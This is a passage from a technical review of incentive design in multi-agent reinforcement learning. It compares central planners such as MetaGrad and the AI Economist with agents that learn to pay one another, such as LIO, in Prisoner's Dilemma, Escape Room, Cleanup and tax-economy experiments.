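With estimated values, the planner distributed four to eleven times as much as with exact values and achieved far less in every game except the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the Stag Hunt was an exception because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there, so players can reach it even under badly designed incentives. The weaker results in the other games matter because nobody can compute exact values for anything larger than a one-move game.

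Redistribution worked best in Chicken, where the planner's main task is to prevent one player from exploiting the other, which it can do by transferring reward from the exploiter to the exploited. Baumann and colleagues argue that the most effective intervention in the Stag Hunt is to make joint hunting more attractive and joint foraging less so. A planner that can only move reward from one player to the other cannot raise or lower both players' rewards at once.

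The average of 69.2% probably combines seven runs at about 99% with three near zero, since that split would produce almost exactly the observed standard deviation of 45.3 points. A workable transfer was available in the failed runs, because taking a little more than 1 from a player that forages alone and giving it to the partner that hunted would make hunting the better choice in every case. The failures more likely came from a weak learning signal for the planner. Total reward in this game is $2 + 4pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities of hunting, so it rises with $p$ at a rate of $4q$. That rate is 1 at the start, when $q$ is 25%, but only 0.04 once the partner hunts 1% of the time. If the players drift towards foraging before the planner has found the right transfer, it has little signal left to learn from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the corresponding rate is always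 2.

### A game with more than one move

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) tested the planner in the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, move on a 3×3 grid and pick up coins of either colour. A player gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, their average reward is 0. The players were now neural networks, and each of the five runs lasted 250,000 episodes of 100 steps. The planner still had access to the values that the players used for learning.

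The players scored above 0 overall, and more than half of the coins they collected were their own colour. None of the runs reached full cooperation, and some gained very little. In one run, a player ended up well below 0 while its partner did well. Baumann suggests this may have happened because the planner was rewarding or punishing a player for picking up any coin, regardless of colour. He calls the results mixed and the training brittle.

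The experiments with matrix games and the Coin Game show that a planner that anticipates updates can teach cooperation, at least in small games. Neither included a planner that did not anticipate updates, so they do not show whether the anticipation was necessary.

### A designer that measures the effect

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MetaGrad, applies the way of learning used in LIO, which Yang also led, to a central *incentive designer* outside the game. As in LIO, the players update and then play a validation episode, and the designer adjusts its incentive function by differentiating back through the updates. In each cycle, the players can make several updates ($M$ in total) while the incentive function stays fixed.

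The players' next update reuses the validation episode, so measuring the effect requires no extra play. Using this episode is also the main way MetaGrad differs from the planner of Baumann and colleagues. Their planner extrapolates from the slope of welfare at the players' old policies, while MetaGrad takes the slope from what the players do after they have learned.

The method allows any number of updates per cycle, but all the experiments used $M = 1$, so they test a designer that looks one update ahead. The designer also had access to the players' parameters and gradients, though Yang and colleagues note that models fitted to the players' observed behaviour could replace these.

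The comparison planner, *dual-RL*, is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose actions are payments and whose reward is the welfare of the current episode. Unlike MetaGrad, it does not anticipate how its payments will change the agents' learning, so it resembles a naive giver rather than a look-ahead one. Yang and colleagues describe it as formally equivalent to the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues' 2020 system for learning tax policy in a simulated economy. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of both planners with the same search procedure.

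### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, the designer could add between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward for each type of move, and its own score fell by the amount it gave. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the designer's best possible score is about 26, because three agents gain 10 each, two lose 1 each, and the designer gives those two slightly more than 1 each. With ten agents and five at the lever, it is about 40. Over eight runs, MetaGrad converged to roughly these scores. In a two-agent version, it learned to give just over 1 to the agent at the lever and nothing to the agent at the door.

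Yang and colleagues tried one version of dual-RL that could choose any amount and three that chose from fixed menus of amounts. Only one of eight runs solved the game. That run used the same random seed as the search for good settings, so its success may be a result of the tuning.

Their explanation is that such a planner has the same problem as the naive giver. It can learn the right payment only by luck, if a payment in an earlier episode has already changed the agents' behaviour and the planner happens to repeat that payment in the episode where the benefit arrives. This rarely happens in Escape Room, because a payment below 1 leaves pulling the lever unprofitable and so produces no improvement for the planner to notice.

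Yang and colleagues also ran the planner of Baumann and colleagues in the two-agent version. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad, and they stopped the runs after 6,000 episodes because training became unstable. They offer two possible reasons: learners that anticipate others' updates can act aggressively to force compliance, and this planner never observes the effects of its payments. The second reason fits the difference between the two methods better, because the first applies mainly when several anticipating agents face each other. The game also had more than one move, as did the Coin Game, which had already caused trouble for this planner.

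The ranking was the same in Cleanup over ten runs. The designer saw the whole map and which agents had used the cleaning beam. It set one amount for cleaning, one for collecting an apple and one for everything else. Under MetaGrad, the designer paid one of the two agents for cleaning while the other picked apples, and welfare was high. Under dual-RL, the agents occasionally fired the beam but immediately competed for any apple that grew, and welfare stayed low.

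### The simulated tax economy

The third test used the AI Economist's environment, Gather-Trade-Build. Agents of differing skill collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The planner sets seven marginal tax rates in each of ten tax periods per episode, and the revenue is divided equally among all agents. The planner's objective is the product of productivity (the agents' total coins) and an index of equality.

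In four runs per method, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both dual-RL and fixed US federal tax rates. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but higher productivity more than made up for this, and even the less skilled agents earned more. Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with agents that had first trained without taxes, as Zheng and colleagues had done to stabilize their planner. MetaGrad again did better than dual-RL, and beat the federal rates except in one run, where welfare suddenly collapsed.

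Dual-RL never outperformed the federal tax rates in this second experiment, although Zheng and colleagues had reported that their planner did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sudden introduction of a tax planner and a training schedule that is hard to tune. They had rebuilt the AI Economist from its published description and used a smaller map, so their result does not show that the original fails. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the original AI Economist matched the optimal tax given by the Saez formula, a standard result in public economics, in a one-step economy. In a four-agent version of Gather-Trade-Build, its tax schedule beat a Saez baseline by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on the product of equality and productivity.

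A standard planner can therefore learn useful taxes, even though it could not learn to pay for one pull of a lever in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues explain that agents in the economy earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets feedback that tracks their behaviour, even if it arrives an episode late. The environment also gives the planner two kinds of immediate feedback. Redistribution changes equality within the episode, before the agents have learned anything. The agents also observe the current tax rates, so a policy that has learned to respond to rates can respond at once, as it would to a promise. The tax economy is thus a weaker test of shaping than Escape Room, and given the derivation, one would expect the gap between the planners to be smaller there, as it is.

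One run also shows a limit of looking only one update ahead. After about 1,300 episodes, MetaGrad had found taxes that left agents of all skill levels with nearly equal incomes, and welfare peaked. But those taxes fell heavily on skilled agents, who gradually learned to work less. Productivity fell until about episode 8,900 and recovered only after the designer had changed the rates. Equality improved immediately, while the loss in productivity built up over thousands of updates, most of which were too far ahead for the designer to take into account.

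### Planners that look further, or wait

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) kept an agent's policy fixed while a learner made 50 updates against it, and only then adjusted the policy, based on the agent's total return over all 50. One version differentiated through all the updates. Another ran each course of learning 256 times with slightly altered policies and moved the policy towards the alterations that had done best. This second method works without access to the learner's parameters.

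In the first experiment, the agent was selfish and could not offer payments, so it shaped its partner through its moves in 12 repeated two-player games. It matched the best alternative strategy in 11 of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned significantly more than every alternative, including a LOLA agent that looked one update ahead. Looking further ahead helped here, against a partner that was in fact a naive learner.

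The second experiment had a planner in the usual sense. Four participants each decided how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, the pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the planner divided it among them. If the planner divided the pool equally, each unit would return only 0.4 to the participant that contributed it. The trained planner achieved higher welfare than equal, random and two kinds of proportional division, and it kept this advantage with human participants in a study of 236 groups. Balaguer and colleagues had to remove 39% of the responses in that study because they were randomly generated to replace participants who had dropped out. They did not test a planner that learns by standard reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports anticipating participants' updates but does not isolate its effect.

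More recent work mostly uses other methods instead of anticipating agents' updates. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a planner a learned model that infers agents' hidden traits, such as skill, and predicts how they will respond to its rules. They report that it achieved higher reward than standard planners, with less real experience, in tax design, team coordination and facility siting. But their theoretical analysis treats each agent's policy as a fixed response to its traits and the current rules. Such a model predicts how agents react to known rules but does not anticipate how a learning update will change their policies, so its success provides little evidence about shaping.

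A planner can also wait for the agents to adapt. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), agents move step by step towards the equilibrium that the current incentives induce, by a process unknown to the planner. The planner observes only their behaviour and changes the incentives on a slower timescale, so the agents have largely adapted before the incentives change much. It doesn't need to know the agents' parameters or differentiate through their learning. The method relies on the agents settling into an equilibrium for each set of incentives, and it avoids the timing problem much as a giver does by updating only after a series of the recipient's episodes.

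How long a planner waits before judging a new tax schedule matters in practice. *LLM Economist* (2025) used language models both to set taxes and to choose how much to work. Workers' utility rose fastest just after the tax brackets changed, while workers were still adjusting how much they worked. A planner that judged the new schedule then would be measuring workers who had not finished responding.

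### From a planner to a selfish player

Baumann distinguishes the *planner perspective*, in which an outsider tries to raise welfare in a dilemma, from the *individual perspective*, in which one player looks for ways to get another to cooperate. He argues that the same kind of reasoning applies to both, and that a player could use the planner's method for its own ends.

He is right about the benefit of paying. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a selfish player, whether that player cooperates or defects. The planner counts only 2, because it also deducts the 1 that the partner gives up by cooperating. The look-ahead term would therefore push a selfish player more strongly towards paying than it pushes the planner.

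The dual-RL planner in Escape Room had everyone's interests as its goal and still did not learn to pay, so making a naive giver more generous would not be enough by itself. The giver also has to be able to learn from what happens after the update.

The planner's cost does not carry over to learners that pay one another, because its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.0002. By a rough calculation from the learning rule, with both players cooperating a quarter of the time, a small increase in the bonus for cooperation raises welfare after the next update by about 0.0014 per unit, while the cost term subtracts about 0.00007. If the planner bore the full cost ($\alpha = 1$), the term would subtract about 0.35, some 250 times the benefit, and the planner would learn to stop paying. Yang and colleagues did deduct the payments of MetaGrad's designer when they scored it in Escape Room. During training, though,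 a separate optimizer handled the cost, with a learning rate about thirteen times smaller than the one for the benefit, so cost and benefit did not have equal influence on what the designer learned.

Revenue-neutral planning comes closest to payments between players, since every bonus comes out of another player's reward. Its 91.4% result in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that transfers between the two players can sustain cooperation without reward from outside. But the planner gives the defector no choice about paying, so it remains open whether a defector would ever learn to pay on its own.

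A group of selfish payers also has a free-rider problem, which a single planner does not. In Escape Room with five agents, three leave through the door with 10 each, and the two at the lever need little more than 2 between them. Any one of the three could pay the whole sum and still come out far ahead, but each would do better if one of the others paid.

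## Experiments with players that learn an incentive function

A selfish player can learn what to pay others the way the incentive designer in the tax economy does, by measuring the effect of its payments after the recipients have updated. In LIO, Yang and colleagues' method, each player adjusts its own incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return.

### One training cycle

Training repeats four steps:

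1. The agents play an episode. At each move, every agent's incentive function sends some amount of reward to each of the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using the sum of its extrinsic reward and the payments it received.
3. The agents play a validation episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its extrinsic return in the validation episode, minus the weighted cost of its payments in the first episode.

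For the last step, the software has to keep each recipient's new parameters $\hat\theta^j$ as a formula that contains the payments, instead of storing them as plain numbers. Giver $i$ then minimizes

$$-\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_t \log \pi_{\hat\theta^j}(\hat a^j_t\mid\hat o^j_t)\sum_{l\ge t}\gamma^{\,l-t}\,\hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_l$$

where the hats mark quantities from the validation episode. This is the usual policy-gradient loss for the recipient's moves, except that the rewards $\hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}$ are the giver's. Because $\hat\theta^j$ contains the payments, automatic differentiation can trace the loss back to the incentive function. If the recipient pulled the lever in the validation episode and the giver then collected 10, the loss favours payments that would have made the pull more likely. The cost has its own, simpler gradient, since it depends directly on the payments.

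In Escape Room, all agents choose and disclose their moves before the incentive functions calculate the incentives, so an incentive can depend on the recipient's current action. Each incentive lies between 0 and a cap, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. Yang and colleagues set these caps high enough to outweigh any penalty or missed reward from cooperating, but the agents still had to learn which actions to reward. A game with larger rewards would need a higher cap, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses the case where rewards change.

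### Two networks with different objectives

| | Policy | Incentive function |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | The agent's moves | The payments to others |
| Maximizes | Extrinsic reward plus payments received | Extrinsic return in the validation episode, minus $\alpha$ times the payments made |
| Learns from | The agent's own episode return | The effect of payments on the recipients' updates |

If the policy were charged for the payments, it could learn to avoid situations in which the incentive function pays. In Escape Room, for example, it could learn to discourage its partner from pulling the lever, because each pull would trigger a payment. When only the incentive function is charged, the policy can learn to use the door without taking the payments into account.

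The rewards an agent receives from other agents also count only towards updating its policy, not its incentive function. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) makes the same choice for agents that learn a separate value function for their incentives, and explains that agents could otherwise learn to keep exchanging positive rewards regardless of what anyone does.

The two networks still affect each other indirectly. An agent's payments change how its partners play, which changes what its own policy learns next.

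### Estimating the other players

In its basic form, LIO uses the recipients' parameters and gradients directly. *D3C* (2020), which proposes a different way of reducing conflict between learners, objects that a LIO agent needs access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which makes the method hard to scale and decentralize. This need for access is a more serious problem than the calculation, which scales fairly well because it adds only one term per recipient. Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room with five agents, three of whom had to pull the lever, and LIO reached the best total reward, which is 17.

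Yang and colleagues therefore built a decentralized version. At the end of each episode, the giver infers the recipient's policy parameters from the recipient's moves, as Baumann and colleagues had proposed for their planner. It then simulates an update to the inferred policy, using the recipient's rewards, and differentiates through that update instead of the real one. These agents solved Escape Room with two and three players, though they learned more slowly.

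The giver no longer reads the recipient's parameters, but it still has to observe or estimate what the recipient sees and what reward it gets, and to know that the recipient learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold wherever paying is feasible, since a giver needs the same information to pay rationally. That seems too strong, because the payer in BELGIC, the bandit algorithm with announced offers, finds a sufficient payment from the recipient's choices alone, without seeing its rewards. Escape Room is also an easy test of the decentralized version, since every agent sees every position, and the positions and moves determine the extrinsic rewards. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when a giver sees only part of what its recipients see.

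### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two LIO agents played 60,000 five-round episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs. Both agents could see both moves from the previous round. Over 20 runs, they converged close to mutual cooperation, with a joint reward near −2 per round. This agrees with the convergence proof, although the agents estimated their gradients from play instead of calculating them exactly.

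Neither agent's policy is trained to benefit its partner, and defecting still earns more than cooperating in the game itself, so mutual cooperation in this experiment depends on both agents being able to pay each other.

### Roles in Escape Room

Yang and colleagues ran the two-agent and three-agent versions of Escape Room 20 times each. Groups of LIO agents came close to the best total reward, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. In the two-agent game, one agent pulled the lever and the other left through the door, while in the three-agent game two agents pulled the lever.

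To see where the payments went, Yang and colleagues classified each agent by whether its final policy favoured the lever or the door. The agents that ended up at the lever were paid for pulling it and received very little for anything else. Those that ended up at the door received almost nothing by the end of training, because rewarding them had a cost and did not help the agents at the lever.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues asked why, in the three-player game, the eventual winner received about as much reward for pulling the lever as the agents that became its helpers. The objective probably explains this. Every agent earns the most at the door, so it benefits when another agent pulls the lever. Until the roles settle, each agent has a reason to reward all the others for pulling.

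The payments also explain why the agents take different roles. In the two-player game with a payment $e$ greater than 1 for pulling the lever, an agent whose partner goes to the door gets $e - 1$ for pulling the lever and 0 for staying put. An agent whose partner pulls the lever gets 10 for going to the door, far more than any payment could give it. Each agent's best move is therefore the opposite of its partner's. Payments give Escape Room the structure of Chicken, where one player usually ends up with the better role, and chance in early training can decide which one.

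### A cleaner and a harvester

In Cleanup, two LIO agents played episodes of 50 steps on a 7×7 map and on a 10×10 map where apples grew back less readily. On both maps they collected nearly as much reward as a single controller that maximized their joint reward. Each result comes from five runs. One agent specialized in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. By the end of training, the cleaner gave no rewards in return.

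The high total is weak evidence that the payments caused it. *D3C* reports that ordinary actor-critic learners, which cannot pay each other, also reached the maximum welfare in this restricted version of Cleanup, although Yang and colleagues had found that such learners failed. The pattern of payments is more informative because it shows what the giver had learned to reward.

Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing the harvester with three scripted partners at regular points in training. One moved around in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. The harvester's incentive function received an image of the map and an indicator of which agents had fired the beam. The indicator is the same for a hit and a miss, so the function had to learn the difference from the image.

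After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, the harvester gave significantly more reward to the partner that cleaned than to the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding missed shots. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had "forgotten" the difference because its real partner was cleaning reliably by then.

The learning rule makes this explanation plausible. Once the real partner stops missing, the giver never has to reward a miss, so the amount it would give for one neither helps nor hurts it. No gradient then keeps that amount at zero, and it can drift as the network changes in other ways.

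Continued exploration can prevent this. In Cleanup, the agents' share of random moves fell to 5%. In Escape Room, it stayed at 10% with two agents and 30% with three, and the incentives remained accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that givers keep providing the right incentives if recipients keep making enough mistakes. LIO therefore keeps its incentive function accurate through practice, and accuracy at one point in training does not guarantee accuracy later.

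Giving other agents rewards for the wrong actions can also disrupt cooperation. Around episode 30,000 on the smaller map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues attribute such lapses to these mistaken rewards, which can occur because all the agents continue to explore.

### What a payment costs the giver

The experiments used very different charges for paying.

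| Game | Largest payment per move | Cost coefficient $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 |
| Escape Room | 2 | 1.0, with a separate optimizer |
| Cleanup | 2 | 0.0001 |

Payments were free in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nearly free in Cleanup. A harvester that sent the maximum of 2 on each of the 50 steps would give away 100 in total, but its incentive function would be charged at most 0.01, a hundredth of the value of an apple. If the harvester bore the full cost, these payments would cost it more than it could earn by picking an apple on every step.

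The coefficient $\alpha$ of 1.0 in Escape Room does not mean that the cost counts as much as the benefit, because Yang and colleagues used a separate Adam optimizer to reduce the cost. Adam, a standard optimizer, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so doubling $\alpha$ hardly changes the steps it takes. The learning rates matter more, and they were 0.0001 for the cost and 0.001 for the benefit. When both gradients point steadily in one direction, the benefit can move a parameter about ten times as far per update as the cost.

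The cost outweighs the benefit mainly where the benefit is absent or its estimate keeps changing sign. It can then remove payments that achieve nothing, such as those from an agent at the lever to the agent at the door, without suppressing the useful ones. The cost therefore works more as a filter on payments than as a price for making them. *D3C* likewise describes the cost term as a penalty meant to keep budgets approximately balanced.

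LIO's results therefore support the claim that a learner maximizing its own extrinsic return can work out whom to reward and for what, provided that giving the reward reduces its own return little or not at all. These experiments do not test whether it would give up its own reward to get another agent to cooperate.

### Why one fixed charge does not fit all of training

Yang and colleagues warn that too large a cost coefficient ends the payments early in training. A simplified calculation for the one-sided Escape Room shows that the suitable value also changes as the recipient learns. The calculation treats the game as a single move and ignores forced exploration. The recipient pulls the lever with probability $p$, a logistic function of one parameter, and learns with a step size of 0.1. A pull raises the giver's reward from −1 to 10, a gain of 11.

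Raising the payment for a pull by a small amount increases the giver's return in the next episode at a rate of $1.1\,p^2(1-p)^2$, while the expected payment grows at a rate of $p$. The incentive function therefore learns to pay more only if

$$\alpha < 1.1\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

| Recipient's probability of pulling the lever | Largest $\alpha$ at which payments grow |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 |
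| 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 0.0026 |
| 0.99 | 0.00011 |

With a full charge of $\alpha = 1$, the giver would learn to pay nothing in every row, even though it would profit greatly from a lasting arrangement. With $\alpha = 0.001$, payments grow until the recipient pulls the lever about 97% of the time. They then start to shrink, because the recipient learns almost nothing from another payment but the giver is still charged for every pull.

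Some results from the experiments fit this pattern. In the one-sided game, payments did not have to stay above the recipient's penalty of 1 throughout training. In one run of the ordinary two-player game, the winner paid its partner in only some episodes. Yang and colleagues suggest that LIO may learn that payment is unnecessary while the recipient is already inclined to cooperate.

Yang and colleagues suggest future work on a charge that adapts during training. The reviewer who asked about the three-player game also wanted to see results for a range of coefficients, and suspected that agents divide into helpers and winners only because the cost stops the helpers from paying the winners. This explanation is unlikely in the two-player Escape Room, where an agent can be paid at most 2, far less than the 10 it gets at the door. It is more plausible in Cleanup, where an apple is worth 1 and a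 single act of cleaning can bring a payment of 2. If both agents kept rewarding each other for cleaning, both might stay at the river instead of picking apples.

A low charge may also hide the free-rider problem among payers. In the five-agent Escape Room that LIO solved, the charge was so low that each of the two agents at the door had little to gain by leaving the payments to the other. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* includes the cost of giving when its agents learn their incentives. It describes how agents that learn early to reward or punish others for the group's benefit tend to be exploited by the rest, after which incentives die out and the group returns to the original dilemma. Its agents learn incentives by a form of Q-learning instead of differentiating through updates as LIO does, so the cost may not be the only reason the outcomes differ.

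### LIO with an ordinary learner

Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that could receive incentive rewards but not give them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating.

| Pair | Moves they learn | Extrinsic reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two LIO agents | Both cooperate | −1 and −1 |
| LIO and ordinary learner | LIO defects, the other cooperates | 0 and −3 |
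| Both defect without payments | Both defect | −2 and −2 |

The LIO agent has no reason to cooperate in this pairing, because nobody rewards it for doing so. It gets the best payoff in the game, and its partner gets the worst.

The partner's total also includes the payments. The partner needs at least 1 per round to prefer cooperating, and the cap is 3, so a sufficient payment brings its total to between −2 and 0. That is no worse than mutual defection and may be better than mutual cooperation. Because payments were free in this experiment, the giver had no reason to keep them low. If it had borne the full cost, it would have done better than under mutual defection only by paying less than 2, which would have left the partner with less than −1.

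The recipient did worse in the one-sided Escape Room. The LIO agent and the ordinary learner together earned close to the maximum of 9, but the learner's average total, including payments, was between −1 and 0, less than the 0 it could have had by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that payments early in training had biased the learner towards pulling the lever. As it explored less, it could keep pulling even when payments no longer covered the penalty.

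This may not last. While payments stay below 1, the recipient's updates favour staying put, though only weakly when it almost always pulls. If it did drift back to staying put, the giver would have a reason to raise the payments again. Meanwhile, the recipient makes a loss that it would have avoided by ignoring the payments from the start.

### Refusing a payment

Chelărescu (2021) describes this outcome as exploitation in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. His measure compares what a recipient earns, including payments, with what it would have earned as an independent learner that ignored them. By this measure, the learner in the one-sided Escape Room was exploited, but the learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not as long as it received at least 1 per round, even though its partner took the best payoff in the game.

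Chelărescu added an action that lets LIO's recipients refuse a payment, and found that refusals prevented exploitation but usually also prevented cooperation. This may be partly because random refusals make payments less effective. If a recipient refuses half of them while exploring, the giver has to offer at least 2 to offset a penalty of 1 on average, and LIO caps payments at 2 in Escape Room.

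Learning when to refuse is also difficult. LIO's payments are never negative, so refusing one cannot raise the recipient's reward for the move it has just made. Refusing helps the recipient avoid a habit for which the giver will later pay too little, but this benefit appears only after further updates. An ordinary learner that could refuse payments would therefore face the same timing problem as a naive giver.

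Contracts let the recipient accept or refuse terms before it acts. Du and colleagues describe methods in which agents propose and accept contracts, some of which promise a side payment for following an agreed course of action. The recipient can then weigh the payment against the reward it would lose over the whole task, instead of learning about that loss one update at a time.

Yang and colleagues write that preventing an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others remains an open problem. They suggest looking for connections with research on reward tampering, in which a learner interferes with the process that determines its reward.

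### When one player manipulates the payments

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, studied deliberate misuse among simulated robots trained with LIO by letting one robot manipulate either its own behaviour or the rewards it gave the others. They measured the effect on all the robots' returns, with ten runs in each environment.

In one condition, the manipulating robot kept giving reward to the others but ignored the reward they gave it. It consistently earned more extrinsic reward than its partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Escape Room with two or four robots. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it reached its own highest payoff, which kept the group from the best joint outcome.

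In Escape Room, the manipulation helped the group learn faster. Two robots reached the best total reward after about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and four robots, two of which had to pull the lever, reached it after 10,500 instead of 14,000. The total was the same as before, but the manipulator got the best role, going to the door. The group probably learned faster because it no longer had to settle who would take that role. The manipulator could not be paid to pull the lever, so the others only had to learn to help it.

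Other kinds of manipulation could harm the group. Large payments that did not depend on the recipients' behaviour sharply reduced how often the robots completed the task. When the manipulator refused to take part or actively tried to lower rewards, the outcome depended on whether the others needed it. Groups of two robots, and groups of four in which three had to pull the lever, never completed the task. When a group of four needed only two at the lever, the other three robots could open the door and leave without the manipulator, and they still reached the best total reward.

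## Direct comparisons of givers in the same game

LIO differs from a naive giver in four ways, so its results alone don't show which of them matter. It takes account of reward that comes after the recipient's update, differentiates through that update, gives reward through a separate network, and is penalized less for giving it. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with other givers in the same games, including some that have only one or two of these features.

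### Giving as an action in Escape Room

The naive givers in Escape Room are policy-gradient learners whose actions include giving reward. In the discrete version, each agent chooses a move and whether to send a gift of fixed size to each of the other agents. Yang and colleagues tried gifts of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, and settled on 2. In the continuous version, a second part of the policy sets an amount between 0 and 2. Whatever an agent gives is subtracted from its own reward, and its policy is trained on this reduced reward because the policy now chooses the gifts.

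Agents that could not give rewards either stayed at the start or rushed to the door, and their total reward was negative. With either kind of gift, some of the 20 runs reached a solution, but results varied widely. Yang and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against relying on ordinary reinforcement learning to learn incentives. The fixed gift size probably didn't cause the unreliability, because agents that could choose any amount were unreliable too.

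The occasional successes are consistent with the derivation, which rules out a steady push towards giving but still allows some runs to succeed by luck. In the discrete version, a move and a gift form a single action. When the partner happens to pull the lever, going to the door earns 10, and going to the door while giving 2 earns 8. Both are far better than anything else the agent can do, so early updates can make both more likely. The gift also turns the partner's −1 for pulling the lever into +1. If the partner learns to pull before the giver learns to leave out the gift, the pair solves the game, at least for a while. Which of them learns first can depend on a few early random moves, which would explain the spread between runs.

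Because each method was tuned separately, the agents also explored at different rates. In the three-agent game, LIO agents still made 30% of their moves at random at the end of training, while discrete givers made 5%. The game needs two agents at the lever, and an agent picks the lever in a third of its random moves. Any two LIO agents therefore both choose it at random in about 1% of steps, compared with 0.03% for two discrete givers. Tuning also tried 30% for the discrete givers, so more exploration alone apparently did not help them. But the search changed one setting at a time and could have missed a good combination.

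### The same baselines in Cleanup

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used actor-critic learners, which have a second network that estimates future reward. Some could not give reward, some could give a fixed reward of 2, and some could choose the amount. They also tested inequity-averse agents, a 2018 design that lowers an agent's reward when it earns more than the others.

Over five runs per method, LIO agents collected significantly more reward than all of these on both maps. The actor-critic agents learned to clean the river, but then competed for the apples that grew.

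The methods differed greatly in how heavily they penalized giving. A gift of 2 takes as much reward from a naive giver as two apples provide, whereas the same gift adds only 0.0002 to the penalty on LIO's incentive function. If gifts took almost no reward from the naive giver, it would still have no reason to reward a cleaner, but its gifts would drift instead of dying out, and some might reach the cleaner. Yang and colleagues did not include a naive giver with LIO's small penalty, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the learning rule.

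The givers' inputs also differed. LIO's incentive function and the continuous giver both received a signal showing which agents had fired the cleaning beam, while the discrete giver had no separate module to receive one.

Yang and colleagues again tuned each method's exploration and learning rates one setting at a time, so they could have missed a better combination for the baselines. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the LIO paper, found the experiments sound but wanted comparisons with more than LOLA-style methods. According to the meta-review, Yang and colleagues' reply resolved some concerns about the evaluation.

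### One possible giver and one recipient

In the ordinary Escape Room, either agent may give reward to the other, so it is hard to tell whose learning led to the result. The one-sided version avoids this problem because only the agent at the door can gain by giving reward. That agent loses reward on every step that its partner does not pull the lever, and it sees the partner's current move before choosing its own.

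Yang and colleagues tested five kinds of giver in this game. The best possible joint return is 9.

| Giver | Counts reward after the update | Differentiates through the update | Separate payment network | Waits for the real update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, fixed gift | No | No | No | No | No cooperation |
| Two-timescale | Yes, after many episodes | No | No | Yes | Slow improvement |
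| LOLA, fixed gift | Yes, one update ahead | Yes | No | No | Cooperation in 2 of 20 runs |
| LIO with one episode | Yes, one update ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Lower reward for the giver, excessive payments |
| LIO | Yes, one update ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close to 9, reached quickly |

Naive givers failed here, although they sometimes succeeded in the ordinary game. This may be because the ordinary game has two potential givers, so either one can start a lucky run of gifts.

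### A giver with a longer horizon

The two-timescale giver has the same actions as the naive giver, but learns over an *epoch* that spans many of the recipient's episodes. It keeps its policy fixed during the epoch while the recipient learns. At the end, it plays test episodes and learns only from its average extrinsic reward in them.

This giver needs no model of the recipient's update. If its gifts taught the recipient to pull the lever, the giver benefits in the test episodes. But it learns from a single reward at the end of the epoch, which covers every decision it made about giving. An epoch of 50 five-step episodes, for example, would contain 250 decisions, and useful gifts would get the same credit as useless ones. LIO learns faster because its derivative connects each gift with the change it caused.

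The comparison with the naive giver comes closest to isolating the horizon, but the recipient and the giver's reward also changed. The recipient was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate estimate for each situation and action, instead of a policy-gradient learner. Yang and colleagues needed a recipient that learns quickly to keep the epochs from becoming impractically long. The two-timescale giver's reward includes only extrinsic reward from the test episodes, so gifts made during the epoch do not reduce it, whereas the naive giver loses the full amount of each gift.

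The longer horizon is still the more likely cause of the improvement. Free gifts alone would give a naive giver no signal in favour of paying, and a recipient that learns faster would not change this as long as it updates only between episodes. Yang and colleagues note that the design applies only to the one-sided two-player game. If both agents were givers, each would have to learn more slowly than the other, which is impossible.

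Language models can also learn to shape a partner if they are trained to maximize reward across several of the partner's updates. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, on repeated games. One copy updated after every 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and maximized its total reward over all five. After training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, while two ordinary learners averaged 1.00 each. As a control, an ordinary learner received a summary of earlier moves in the episode, but it did not learn to shape its partner. The shaper could not give its partner extra reward and influenced it only through its moves.

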